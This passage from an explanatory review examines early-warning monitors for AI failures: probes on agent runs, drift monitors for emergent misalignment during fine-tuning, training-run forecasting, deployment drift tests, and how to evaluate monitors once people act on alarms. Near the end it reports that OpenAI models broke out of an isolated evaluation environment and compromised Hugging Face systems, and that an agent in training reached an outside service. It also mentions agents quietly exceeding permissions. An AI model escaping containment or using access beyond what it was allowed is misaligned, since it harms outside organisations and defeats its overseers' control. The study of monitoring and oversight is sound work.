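| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22% | 35% | 17% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 30% | 47% | 27% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19% | 36% | 21% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 3% | 25% | 14% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8% | 55% | 42% |

These savings include the tokens that successful runs would have used if the monitor had not stopped them. They were also measured by replaying recorded runs, so they don't show what an operator would gain by stopping live ones. Average recall was within 2.4 percentage points of its target in every setting, but in a separate check on TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, the policy exceeded its 10% loss budget in 4 of 20 random splits of the data.

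When successful runs were scarce, the method stopped very few runs. On ALFWorld, where Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 of 477 attempts, the method saved between 2% and 4% of tokens. Stopping few runs is sensible when a monitor has too little data to set a safe threshold.

### A hard task, an early mistake or a coming error?

Ruan and colleagues labelled only the final outcome, so their study can't directly show whether the probes detected a hard task, detected a mistake the agent had already made or predicted one it was about to make. Only the last would be an early warning of the mistake, but the token savings would be the same in all three cases.

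Task difficulty is the simplest explanation for the probe's AUROC of 0.86 after one action on TextCraft. Some items need longer recipes than others, and a probe could detect a long recipe in a task it had never seen. The agent may also have misread the recipe in its first action. On WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted failure poorly after the first round, so the difficulty of the request probably doesn't explain the later result by itself. Between the first and third rounds, the agent may have seen poor search results or chosen the wrong product. The rise in AUROC is as consistent with the probe detecting one of these problems as with it forecasting a later error.

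The study's comparison with visible behaviour also doesn't show how much of the result came from task difficulty. At a 5% false-alarm budget on WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, the activation probe saved 42% of tokens, while a behavioural monitor saved 10%. But the behavioural monitor used only a few simple measures, such as the model's confidence in its words, the length of the text and the number of error messages, and none of these describes the task. Comparing the probe with a classifier that reads the task description would show the effect of difficulty.

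Each model attempted every TextCraft task eight times and every WebShop task four times, so researchers could also use the recorded runs to compare failed and successful attempts at the same task, as suggested earlier for unfinished reasoning. If the failed attempts still scored higher after the same round, researchers would then need to find the first mistake in each one to tell whether the high score came before it.

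### A robot with a covered camera

One robot study, *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026), did define an onset for its failures. It tested OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, on five simulated tasks. The model succeeded in 57 of 100 runs with normal images, but in only 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

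One study trained a probe to recognise steps shortly before a robot's failure. In failed runs, the probe distinguished the last 15 steps before the failure began from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. Because both kinds of step came from failed runs, it couldn't succeed just by recognising which runs would fail. A comparison method, which measured how much the robot's chosen action changed when the image shifted slightly, scored 0.496, no better than chance.

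However, Mahato and Ren caution that the probe may have detected the visual change, a familiar starting position or similar neighbouring images instead of an approaching failure. The training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The rectangle was present throughout, so detecting it wouldn't separate late steps from early ones, but detecting how far a familiar run had progressed could. On runs where the camera image jittered instead, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.689. Those runs also shared the same starting positions, so they don't test the probe on new situations either.

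The rule for dating the start of a failure causes another problem. The software used the first wrong grasp, dropped object or stall, or the time limit if it found none of these. It recorded a stall only after the robot had made almost no progress for 25 steps. The 15 steps before that point are therefore part of the stall, and a probe that scores well on them is recognising that the robot is already stuck. For failures dated from the time limit, a probe could do well by tracking elapsed time. Nobody checked the recorded start times by hand.

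The alarms were also frequent. Mahato and Ren set the threshold so that 5% of steps in runs with normal images scored above it, and required two high scores in a row for an alarm. The best probe still raised an average of 3.32 alarms per run on those same images. Some may have been correct, since the robot often failed with normal images too, but the 5% limit per step clearly didn't keep the number of alarms per run low.

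With the rectangle in place and the robot pausing during each alarm, the best probe had an average lead of 182 steps, but it also raised about ten alarms per run. A probe on another layer had a longer lead of 335 steps, although its AUROC in this test was only 0.557. The researchers had trained both probes to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure, so first alarms this early were probably false alarms in runs that later failed. Under the rule that Winterhalder and colleagues used for seizures, these alarms would not count as successful predictions.

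### Comparing the four studies

All four studies are preprints from 2026, and their leads can't be ranked against one another because each measures something different.

| Study | Onset rule | Alarm unit | False-alarm budget | Lead | Main comparators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefixGuard | None, uses the end of the run | Task | 10% of successful runs | 0.15–0.39 of the run, with misses as zero | Log monitors, a language model |
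| Ruan and colleagues | None, uses the final outcome | Task | 3% to 10% of successful runs | Not measured, 25%–60% of tokens saved at a 10% budget | Simple measures of behaviour |
| Baidya and colleagues | None for scoring alarms | Task or conversation | None | Share of the run before the alarm, only for runs with one | Simpler predictor, language models |
| Mahato and Ren | First wrong grasp, drop or stall, otherwise the time limit | Step for the threshold, run for the alarm count | 5% of steps with normal images | 182 steps, with ten alarms per run | Changes in the chosen action |

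With simulated tasks, researchers can test more directly when failure became likely. They could save the state of the environment after every step of a failed run, then have the same agent attempt the rest of the task 20 times from each saved state. Suppose 14 of the 20 attempts succeed from the state after step 4, but only one succeeds from the state after step 5. The action at step 5 then probably caused the failure, so an alarm at step 4 would be a warning and an alarm at step 6 would be late.

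The chance of success may instead fall gradually. Before looking at the alarms, the researchers would then have to choose a cut-off, such as half the initial success rate. A 20-step run would need 400 continuations, which takes a lot of compute, but a sample of failed runs would be enough to estimate how many of a monitor's alarms came while the agent could still have succeeded.

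## Does drift warn of a model going wrong in training or in use?

Researchers save copies of a model during training and can test each one to find out roughly when the model's behaviour changed. This makes failures in training easier to date than failures in an agent's task, and it lets researchers check whether a change inside the model came before the change in behaviour. But training is supposed to change the model, so good runs drift too, and a monitor has to distinguish them from bad ones.

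### Trait drift during fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from narrow fine-tuning data to unrelated subjects. It hardly shows up in the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data. Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor from the training loss alone, and it missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 16% of the safe ones.

Their own monitor relies on the seven trait directions described earlier. To find the one for honesty, they gave the original model five instructions that called for honesty and five that called for the opposite, and paired each with 30 questions. They then averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the honesty direction d. The drift at checkpoint k is

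Δs(k) = (h(k) − h(0)) · d,

where h(k) is the average activation on the 115 neutral prompts at that checkpoint and h(0) is the same average before fine-tuning.

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven drifts. To measure the actual rate, the researchers asked each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built the monitor on four datasets and tested it on three others: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and harmless number sequences.

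In the first version of the preprint, the monitor missed 2.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.9% of safe ones. The current version counts a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers are misaligned, up from 5%. In the current version, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%).

These rates describe how well the monitor labels checkpoints, and many of the dangerous checkpoints come well after the behaviour has changed. The monitor did much less well on timing. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the first alarm came before the measured behaviour crossed the 6% line in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The median lead was zero and the mean was 0.4 training steps, with checkpoints ten steps apart. Nghiem and colleagues now describe the monitor as a way to screen checkpoints that takes little compute,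 rather than a consistent advance warning. An operator who gave every checkpoint the 72 questions would have detected the change about as soon, but would have had to generate and grade the answers each time.

All five false alarms came in runs that later crossed the threshold. Scoring each checkpoint separately counts these alarms as errors, even though they include the only early warnings in the test.

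Small differences in timing also mean little here. If 6% of a model's answers are misaligned, the rate measured on 72 answers can easily be off by three percentage points by chance, which could move the crossing a checkpoint or more in either direction.

The monitor raised no alarm in the 12 runs on number sequences, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 22% per run. Number sequences are also an easy control because training on them barely changes the model. The researchers therefore added a harder control by fine-tuning models on the same questions about extreme sports with either dangerous or harmless answers. The monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones. The results on Llama show that the monitor doesn't simply measure how much the model has changed. Harmless training moved the activations 72% as far as dangerous training did,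 but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high.

The monitor depends heavily on the conditions under which the researchers calibrated it. Most of their runs used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. When they applied the monitor unchanged to runs that updated all the weights, it still ranked checkpoints well (AUROC 0.92 to 0.93) but missed about 22% of the dangerous ones. In those runs the drift reached its full size within ten steps, so it could no longer indicate how far the misalignment had progressed.

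The drift monitor was also tested on two models with 14 billion parameters. It transferred well to Phi-4, but on Qwen 14B the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint. Refitting it on Qwen's own data reduced the misses to 16%. The monitor also failed, even after recalibration, on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. This makes sense because drift measures how far a model has moved from that starting point.

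### Dating the internal change separately

A median lead of zero is about what we should expect, because the random forest learned to predict the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint. Its ideal alarm would coincide with the change in behaviour. To test for a precursor, researchers could train it to predict the rate 20 or 50 steps later and check whether it is more accurate than a simple extrapolation of the current rate.

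Another approach is to date the internal and behavioural changes independently. In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Arnold and Lörch date the behavioural change using order parameters, a term from physics for quantities that change sharply when a material passes from one phase to another, as magnetisation does when iron cools. Their order parameters are plain-English descriptions of behaviour, and a language model judges how closely the answers at each stage of fine-tuning fit them.

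*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) found that behaviour changed substantially later than a peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data push on the model's weights at each step. The paper calls this peak an early-warning signal. The result is encouraging because a monitor needs a gap between precursor and onset. But nobody can recognise a peak until the norm has started to fall, so the usable warning time is shorter than the gap. A large gradient also shows only that the model is under strong pressure to change. Researchers would need to count how often the norm peaks in harmless fine-tuning before an operator could use these peaks as an alarm.

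### Can anyone tell that a run will fail?

Many training runs fail in plainer ways, and developers would like to stop them before they use up their allotted computing time. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether language models and other forecasters can predict these failures. Their main benchmark contains 682 real training runs. A forecaster is given the first 20% of a run's curve, its settings and a description with code excerpts, and predicts the rest of the curve.

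They score each forecast against the simplest alternative, which is to repeat the last observed value:

skill = 1 − (forecast's error / error from repeating the last value).

A perfect forecast scores 1 and a useless one scores 0 or less. For several runs, they average the error ratios geometrically before subtracting.

| Runs | Best language model | Best curve fitter in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|
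| Pretraining (loss) | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning (loss) | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning (mostly reward) | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Community runs (mixed) | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Pretraining is a model's first and longest stage of training, and reinforcement learning trains it by rewarding good outputs. Loss curves in pretraining are usually smooth, so their shape mostly shows whether a run is going wrong. Reward curves in reinforcement learning are noisy, and community runs also have sparse logs. Zhao and colleagues thinned the well-kept logs to the same density and added comparable noise, which reproduced 95% of the gap between pretraining and reinforcement learning in a best-case fit made with hindsight.

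The forecasts can help choose between runs. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model with and without a code change that took effect only after the observed part of the curve. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 picked the run that would end lower in all 36 pairs. Picking whichever run was leading at the 20% mark was right for 46% of the pairs.

Predicting failure was much harder. Zhao and colleagues tested monitors on 100 runs that failed and 200 matched runs that didn't. When the failure was 2% of the planned budget away, the two best language models ranked a failing run above a healthy one 73% of the time (an AUROC of 0.73). When it was 10% away, the language models' AUROCs were between 0.61 and 0.67. Two curve forecasters used as monitors did no better than chance at any distance from the failure.

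The researchers then ran each monitor at successive checkpoints, allowing false alarms on up to one in five healthy runs. The best monitor, a set of boosted decision trees that used simple statistics of the curve, caught 41% of the failures; the upper end of the confidence interval was 51%. Language models that were also given the settings, description and code caught 36%.

A false-alarm rate of 20% is high. At that rate, random alarms would catch about 20% of failures if failing runs lasted as long as healthy ones, so the best monitor caught roughly twice as many as chance would. If a laboratory started 1,000 runs and 100 of them were going to fail, stopping every run with an alarm would end 41 failing runs and 180 healthy ones. That might be acceptable for cheap experiments that are easy to restart, but hardly for a run that costs millions of dollars.

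One rule did better, but Zhao and colleagues rightly excluded it. It raised an alarm when the KL divergence, which here measures how far a model has moved from a reference version of itself, passed a threshold. The researchers had used the same quantity to label 38 of the 100 failures, so for those runs the alarm and the label were not independent. Including the rule would have overstated how well the field can give early warning.

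*Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) reports a more optimistic result. Its classifier caught 270 of 289 failures that came after the observed part of training. The classifier used more than the loss curve, including the growth of the weights and the ratio of signal to noise in the gradients. The failures were also easier to predict, because a run counted as failed if its final accuracy was too low to be useful, and a network that will learn too little often shows it in the first few epochs (passes through the training data). Most of the 19 missed runs looked normal for the first five epochs and then either levelled off just below the usable level or suddenly collapsed, and a warning would be most useful before a sudden collapse.

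### Monitors inside the training process

The weak results in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* come from monitors that use only the data developers normally log. Signals from inside the training process might show trouble sooner. *Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability* claims that monitors designed for particular faults can warn of them thousands of steps ahead.

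One of these faults occurs in attention, the part of a model that lets each token draw on others. To save memory and time, developers often compute attention with low-precision numbers. The rounding errors can be biased, so that instead of cancelling out they keep pushing the weights in the same few directions. The monitor looks for this concentration. It takes the change in the attention weights over a recent window, 500 steps in the current version of the preprint, and breaks it into independent directions with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The effective number of directions is

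exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σ σⱼ².

If four directions are equally strong, the formula gives 4. If one direction accounts for 97% of the total and the other three for 1% each, it gives about 1.2. Looking at recent changes instead of the weights themselves matters because the weights still largely reflect their values from before the fault.

In the first version of the preprint, the researchers compared a run that had this fault with one healthy run. In the faulty run, the effective number of directions collapsed between steps 10,000 and 14,000, and the loss diverged near step 22,000, a lead of 8,000 to 12,000 steps. The current version has one healthy run and three runs with faults of different severity. In the run with the most severe fault, the effective number of directions had fallen to 87% of the healthy run's value by step 15,000. The loss and the model's test scores kept improving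 until near step 19,000, when the loss began to rise.

The gap between these dates looks real and is large enough for engineers to act on. Whether it counts as early warning depends on when the fault began. The fault was already damaging the weights when the measure reacted, so the monitor detects an existing problem before the usual measures show it. That is still valuable to someone deciding whether to roll back a run.

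The healthy controls are the weak point. A single healthy run can't show how much the measure varies between healthy runs. Even if a monitor raised no alarm on that run, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 95%. The researchers also date the warning from the point where the faulty run's curve diverges from the healthy one, but an operator with one expensive run has no matching healthy run to compare it with.

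In the run with the mildest fault, a related measure of how the updates change attention was 10% below the healthy run's value by step 35,000, but the paper marks no upturn in the loss. An alarm there might have been a very early warning or a false one. In the run with the most severe fault, the same measure was about 13% below the healthy run's value at step 15,000, so it might be hard to set a threshold that warns well ahead of the severe fault's effects without also flagging the mild fault.

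The paper's second monitor has a similar problem. In a large model, a router decides which parts process each token, and this monitor measures how evenly the router spreads its choices. A sharp fall in this measure coincided with unstable training at high learning rates. But in several runs the measure fell early and then recovered, so an alarm at the first fall would sometimes have been false. The two monitors may be more useful for locating a fault than for timing it. Under the severe attention fault, the attention measure dropped by 13% while the router's measure stayed within 0.6% of normal.

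*Transport Instability Coordinates for Early-Warning Tests of Training Loss Spikes* describes a design closer to what a validation needs. At each measured step, the monitor tries several temporary updates, records how far each would move the model's internal representations, and then estimates the chance of a loss spike within a future window. The paper reports that this monitor does better than the loss trend, the gradient norm and elapsed time at the same false-alarm budget. Its main experiments used learning rates near the point where training becomes unstable, so spikes were probably more common than in ordinary runs.

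If developers trained a model to keep any of these signals low, that signal would stop being independent evidence. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem, Goodhart's law, in which a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

### Drift in deployment is not the same as harm

Once a model is in use, its weights may stay fixed while the world around it changes. Operators often look for such changes by comparing recent inputs with those from a reference period. They can do this without checking the model's answers, but the comparison doesn't show whether the answers have become worse.

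Let P(x) be the share of requests of type x and e(x) the model's error rate on them. The overall error rate is

R = Σ P(x) e(x).

An input drift detector monitors P(x), the distribution of inputs, but the operator cares about the overall error rate R, which also depends on e(x), the error rate on each input. Suppose a customer-service model gets 2% of billing questions and 10% of technical questions wrong. If 80% of the questions are about billing and the rest are technical, R is 3.6%.

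| What happens | Billing share | Errors on billing / technical | Overall errors | Do the inputs drift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 80% | 2% / 10% | 3.6% | – |
| A new help page answers most technical questions | 95% | 2% / 10% | 2.4% | Yes |
| A faulty product brings in technical questions | 40% | 2% / 10% | 6.8% | Yes |
| The company changes its refund policy | 80% | 15% / 10% | 14% | No |

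An input monitor would raise an alarm when the help page made the model more accurate, but would not raise one when the new refund policy quadrupled the model's errors. Statisticians call a change in the inputs "covariate shift" and a change in the right answer to the same input "concept shift". Monitors of an agent's own behaviour, such as the drift index in *Agent Drift*, have a related problem, because an agent that starts to choose different tools may have got worse or better.

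### Testing for harm continuously

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, proposed testing the error rate itself. The operator first decides how much worse the model may become. The test raises an alarm only when the evidence shows that the current error rate exceeds the original by more than this tolerance, so it ignores harmless drift. It needs the correct answers for at least some cases, though they can arrive late.

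The test also has to remain valid under repeated checking. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the operator checks the data once. If the operator repeats the test after every new case, a model exactly at the limit will eventually trigger a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check as often as they like.

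One way to build such a test is to use bets. Suppose a model's original error rate is 5% and the operator tolerates up to 7%. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on each checked answer, at odds that would be fair if 7% of answers were wrong. If she suspects the true rate is 12%, her best bet multiplies her money by 1.71 (0.12/0.07) after a wrong answer and by 0.95 (0.88/0.93) after a right one.

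While the error rate is 7% or less, she can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, her chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. Setting the alarm at $20 therefore keeps the probability of any false alarm over the system's whole life to at most 5%.

If the error rate rises to 12% as soon as she starts, the logarithm of her money grows by about 0.016 per checked answer on average. The alarm requires growth of ln(20), or about 3.0, which takes about 190 answers. If the rate rises to only 9%, the alarm takes about 1,060 answers, even if she adjusts her bet for that rate. As in Lorden's bound, the delay is the evidence needed divided by the evidence per case.

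The number of users affected can be much larger. If reviewers check one answer in a hundred, the model has given about 19,000 answers by the time they have checked 190. About 1,300 of those 19,000 are wrong but would have been right before. Any delay in getting the reviewers' verdicts adds to these numbers.

A change that comes late is harder to detect, because the gambler loses money while the model is healthy and has to win it back first. Resetting her to $1 whenever she falls below it solves this and turns the test into CUSUM. But the reset removes the lifetime guarantee, so the operator has to limit the rate of false alarms instead. To keep that rate to at most one per 10,000 checked answers on average, the alarm threshold has to be $10,000, which raises the delay to about 570 answers.

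### When nobody checks the answers

Many operators have few or no verdicts on their model's answers. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou et al., 2024) replaces those verdicts with a second model that learns to estimate the first one's errors, and reports that false alarms stayed under control across several kinds of shift. This can work when the mix of inputs changes, as with the faulty product, because the second model may already have learned that the first makes more errors on technical questions. It couldn't detect the new refund policy, because the questions and answers would look exactly as before and the second model learned what counts as an error under the old policy.

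WATCH, by Prinster and colleagues (2025), does use correct answers. It measures how unusual each new case is compared with earlier ones and bets that unusual cases will become more frequent. It also reweights the earlier cases to match the new mix of inputs, so a mild change in that mix needn't raise an alarm. If the cases still look too unusual after reweighting, either the correct answers have changed or the inputs have moved beyond anything in the earlier data. WATCH is designed to tell these two apart, which is useful because they call for different repairs.

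All of these tests detect harm that has already begun, and those that rely on checked answers also have to wait for the checks. Input drift can come first. In the faulty-product example, an operator might see technical questions increasing within hours, long before reviewers had checked enough answers to confirm more errors. The drift alarm would be a good reason to check more answers straight away, though not to shut the model down, since the help page would have set it off too. Raising the share of checked answers from one in a hundred to one in ten would cut the number of answers given before the checks raised an alarm from 19,000 to about 1,900.

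## How should a monitor be tested when people act on its alarms?

When an operator acts on an alarm and prevents the failure, the records show an alarm with no failure after it, just as they would for a false alarm. The monitor therefore looks worse in later data as people prevent more failures.

Suppose an agent gets 1,000 tasks and would fail 100 of them without help. Its monitor raises an alarm on 80 of those 100 tasks and on 45 of the other 900. People step in after every alarm and prevent 60 of the 80 failures.

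| | If nobody acts | In the records after people act |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 40 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 10.9% |
| Precision | 64% | 16% |

The monitor is the same in both columns. If people had rescued all 80 runs, its detection rate and precision would both have been zero. Interventions can also make the monitor look better than it is, because when one causes a healthy run to fail, a false alarm appears correct.

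Retraining on these records makes the problem worse. The 60 rescued runs are labeled "healthy", so the new monitor learns not to raise alarms on similar runs, and the failures return. If the operator stops every run at its first alarm, the stopped runs have no outcomes to learn from. Gao makes a related point about agents that retry a task. Stopping at the first alarm prevents later attempts, so a test that scores all ten attempts can't predict how this policy would perform.

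The same difficulty arises in training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking how often monitors flag misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning and using the flags to help decide whether to continue or modify a run. Once engineers have modified a run, nobody can tell whether it would have gone wrong without the change.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

The simplest remedy is to run the monitor silently. It scores live cases and stores its alarms, but nobody sees them until the outcomes are known. The sepsis study at three hospitals near Boston ran its monitor this way. Silent running measures detection and false alarms at the real base rate, but it can't show whether acting on the alarms would have helped. It also lets preventable failures happen, which is acceptable for repetition loops but hard to defend for an agent that might delete a customer's database.

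An operator who already acts on alarms can test the monitor by withholding a random share of them. Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 alarms and the operator withholds 200 at random. If 128 of those 200 runs fail, the monitor's precision is about 64%, give or take 7 points. If 128 of the other 800 runs also fail, the intervention has cut failures among flagged runs from 64% to 16%. Because chance alone decided which alarms people saw, differences between the runs are unlikely to explain a gap this large. For retraining, the engineer leaves out the 800 runs that people acted on and counts each withheld run five times to represent all 1,000.

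The lottery should assign whole tasks, because one task can raise several alarms. It should also exclude any alarm that might signal an unacceptable failure, so its results won't apply to those alarms.

In a simulated environment, researchers can observe what happens with and without an intervention by saving the run at the alarm, resuming several copies from that point, and intervening in only some of them. This is the same method suggested earlier for finding when an agent's failure became likely. If nine of ten untouched copies fail and only four of ten copies with the intervention do, the alarm was probably right and the intervention probably helped. Researchers need several copies of each kind because agents behave partly at random. They can't use this method when a run involves something they can't copy, such as a real customer or a website that has already accepted an order.

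| Method | What it measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Detection, false alarms and lead time in real use | Preventable failures happen, and the benefit of acting stays unknown |
| Random withholding | Precision, and the effect of acting on an alarm | Some preventable failures happen |
| Resumed copies | Both outcomes from the same starting point | Works only where researchers can save and restore everything |

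An operator may never learn of some failures, such as an agent quietly exceeding its permissions, unless someone looks for them. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI passes a random 5% of the activity that its first-stage probes don't flag to a more careful reviewer. Each failure found in such a sample represents about 20 in all the unflagged activity. The reviewer is itself a language model, so it can also miss failures, and the estimate leaves those out.

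### A critic that predicted failure and caused it

A correct alarm can still lead to a bad intervention. In *The Intervention Paradox*, a preprint that Gao cites, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic. The critic reads an agent's run as it unfolds and estimates the probability that the task will fail. It had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks kept out of its training.

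The researchers then let the critic intervene whenever its estimate passed 60%, up to three times per task. An intervention either undid the agent's latest action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. They tested both forms with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, which gave four variants. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed alone and with whichever variant did best.

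| Agent's model | HotPotQA (research questions) | GAIA (assistant tasks) | ALFWorld (simulated home) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% / 54.7% | 18.9% / 14.5% | 5.8% / 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% / 70.3% | 34.4% / 31.1% | 14.7% / 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% / 38.5% | 46.7% / 16.7% | 16.1% / 16.6% |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, no variant beat the agent working alone, and MiniMax lost more than 25 points on each. Intervention helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed. The only statistically significant gain was Qwen's 2.8 points there (p = 0.014), which was the best of four results and close to the smallest effect the study could detect.

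Interruption itself seems to have done most of the harm, with the critic's bad timing adding little. In a separate comparison with Qwen on HotPotQA, the agent completed 57% of tasks alone, 51% with the critic, and 49% when the researchers interrupted it equally often at random steps. The two-point difference between the critic and random interruption could easily be chance, since there were only 100 tasks.

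Nearly all the harm on HotPotQA came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent alone would have succeeded immediately. The agent often abandoned a correct answer, switched to an unnecessary search and triggered more interventions until the critic had used all three. It then often failed to recover, even with plenty of steps left. An operator would record such a run as a very early alarm followed by a failure, and so would count it as a successful warning with a long lead time.

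Perfect prediction wouldn't have helped much either. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that intervening only in the runs that were going to fail would have raised success on HotPotQA by 4 to 8 points. Running the agent twice and always picking the better result would have added 7 to 11 points. Intervention rescued 11% to 18% of failures, depending on the model, while a plain second attempt rescued 23% to 31%.

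The success of second attempts also shows a weakness in the study's method. The researchers called a task "recovered" if the agent failed alone and succeeded with the critic, and "disrupted" if the reverse happened. But if a quarter of failures disappear on a second attempt, some recoveries and disruptions must be due to luck. Luck cancels out in the overall change in success, but it inflates the separate recovery and disruption rates. Resuming several copies from the same state would reduce this problem.

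A critic may also be accurate mainly because it has learned which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that reached an AUROC of 0.841 on a coding benchmark using only fixed properties of each task, before the agent had started. Undoing an action doesn't make a hard task easier, so this kind of prediction is more useful for deciding which model should attempt the task, or whether any should.

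### The break-even rule

Suppose a share π of tasks would fail without help, and the monitor has a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f. Let r be the share of correctly flagged runs that the intervention rescues, and q the share of wrongly flagged healthy runs that it ruins. Then

change in success rate = πdr − (1 − π)fq.

Intervention raises the success rate only if it rescues more runs than it ruins. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of failing runs and 10% of healthy ones, and intervening rescues 30% of the failing runs it flags but ruins 50% of the healthy ones. At a failure rate of 20%, intervention rescues 4.8% of all runs and ruins 4.0%, a gain of 0.8 percentage points. At a failure rate of 10%, it rescues 2.4% and ruins 4.5%, a loss of 2.1 points. Gains and losses are equal at a failure rate of about 17%, so an operator who switches to an agent that fails less often may need to turn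 off the interventions.

Equivalently, the monitor's precision must exceed q/(r + q), which is 62.5% in this example. The monitor meets that threshold at the higher failure rate, where its precision is 67%, but not at the lower one, where it is 47%. This version of the rule treats every failure as equally bad. If a failure does far more harm than a ruined task, each term should be weighted by the harm involved, as with the alarm thresholds discussed earlier.

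Vasudev and colleagues use a shorter rule, in which the failure rate has to exceed

disruption rate / (recovery rate + disruption rate).

The recovery rate is a share of all failures and the disruption rate is a share of all successes, so both already include the effects of the critic's misses and false alarms. The researchers recommend estimating these rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. On ALFWorld, a 50-task pilot with Qwen gave a recovery rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%, so acting on alarms should help only if the agent's failure rate is above 82%. The failure rate was 89%, and performance improved in the full test, as expected.

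The pilot's margin was small, however. Qwen succeeded on only about five of the 50 tasks in each pass, so the disruption rate is estimated from very few runs. If the true rates were 8% and 75%, the threshold would be 90% and intervening would not have been justified under the rule.

A small pilot can reveal a collapse like MiniMax's, but it can't measure a gain of 0.8 points. An operator would need about 39,000 tasks in each of two randomly assigned groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain. Randomising only the flagged tasks is more efficient, because the others add only noise when intervention can't affect them. This design would need about 3,200 alarms in each group, which this monitor would produce in roughly 27,000 tasks.

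### Lead time that people can use

How many runs an intervention can rescue also depends on how much of the lead is left when it takes effect:

usable lead = lead time − delivery time − review time − response time.

If an alarm comes 20 minutes before a failure, takes 2 minutes to reach a reviewer and 10 to assess, and the reviewer needs 5 more to stop the agent, the usable lead time is 3 minutes.

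False alarms delay the review of every alarm. Suppose a monitor raises 40 alarms a day and each takes 15 minutes to review. One reviewer working eight hours a day would face ten hours of work, so the backlog would grow by two hours a day. After five working days, a new alarm would wait ten working hours before anyone read it, even though the monitor still raises alarms as quickly as it did on the first day.

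Reviewers may also stop responding, as Axelsson feared they would once half the alarms are false. If reviewers ignored half the alarms at random, both terms of the break-even rule would halve, and so would any gain. In practice they probably skip the alarms that look false, so ignored alarms can't replace randomly withheld ones. A low failure rate among ignored alarms may only reflect the reviewers' good judgement.

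OpenAI has limited its alerts because of false alarms. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), only alerts from the training of its most advanced models can page someone at any hour. Alerts from most other monitored work reach people during working hours, so one raised at 7 p.m. on a Friday could wait 62 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. OpenAI has turned off paging for its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Diario TI also reports that OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the monitored activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

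### One alert, two clocks

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). OpenAI then strengthened its monitors. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) describes the new system, in which probes pass suspicious activity to increasingly thorough reviewers.

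To test the system, OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from July. NDTV Profit reports that an alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the point when the real agents breached Hugging Face. The lead time is about minus 30 minutes if the failure began with the escape, and more than 30 hours if it began with the outside breach. The second figure matters more for an operator who wants to protect other companies. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI believes the alert would have given its responders enough time to interrupt the agents.

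A live incident in September gives some idea of how long a response takes. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitors raised an alarm about 15 minutes after an agent in training reached an outside service, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But OpenAI didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours had passed. A response that slow would still have left more than 27 of the 30 hours in the July replay. In September, most of the delay came after a person started the review, so a faster monitor could have saved at most about 15 minutes.

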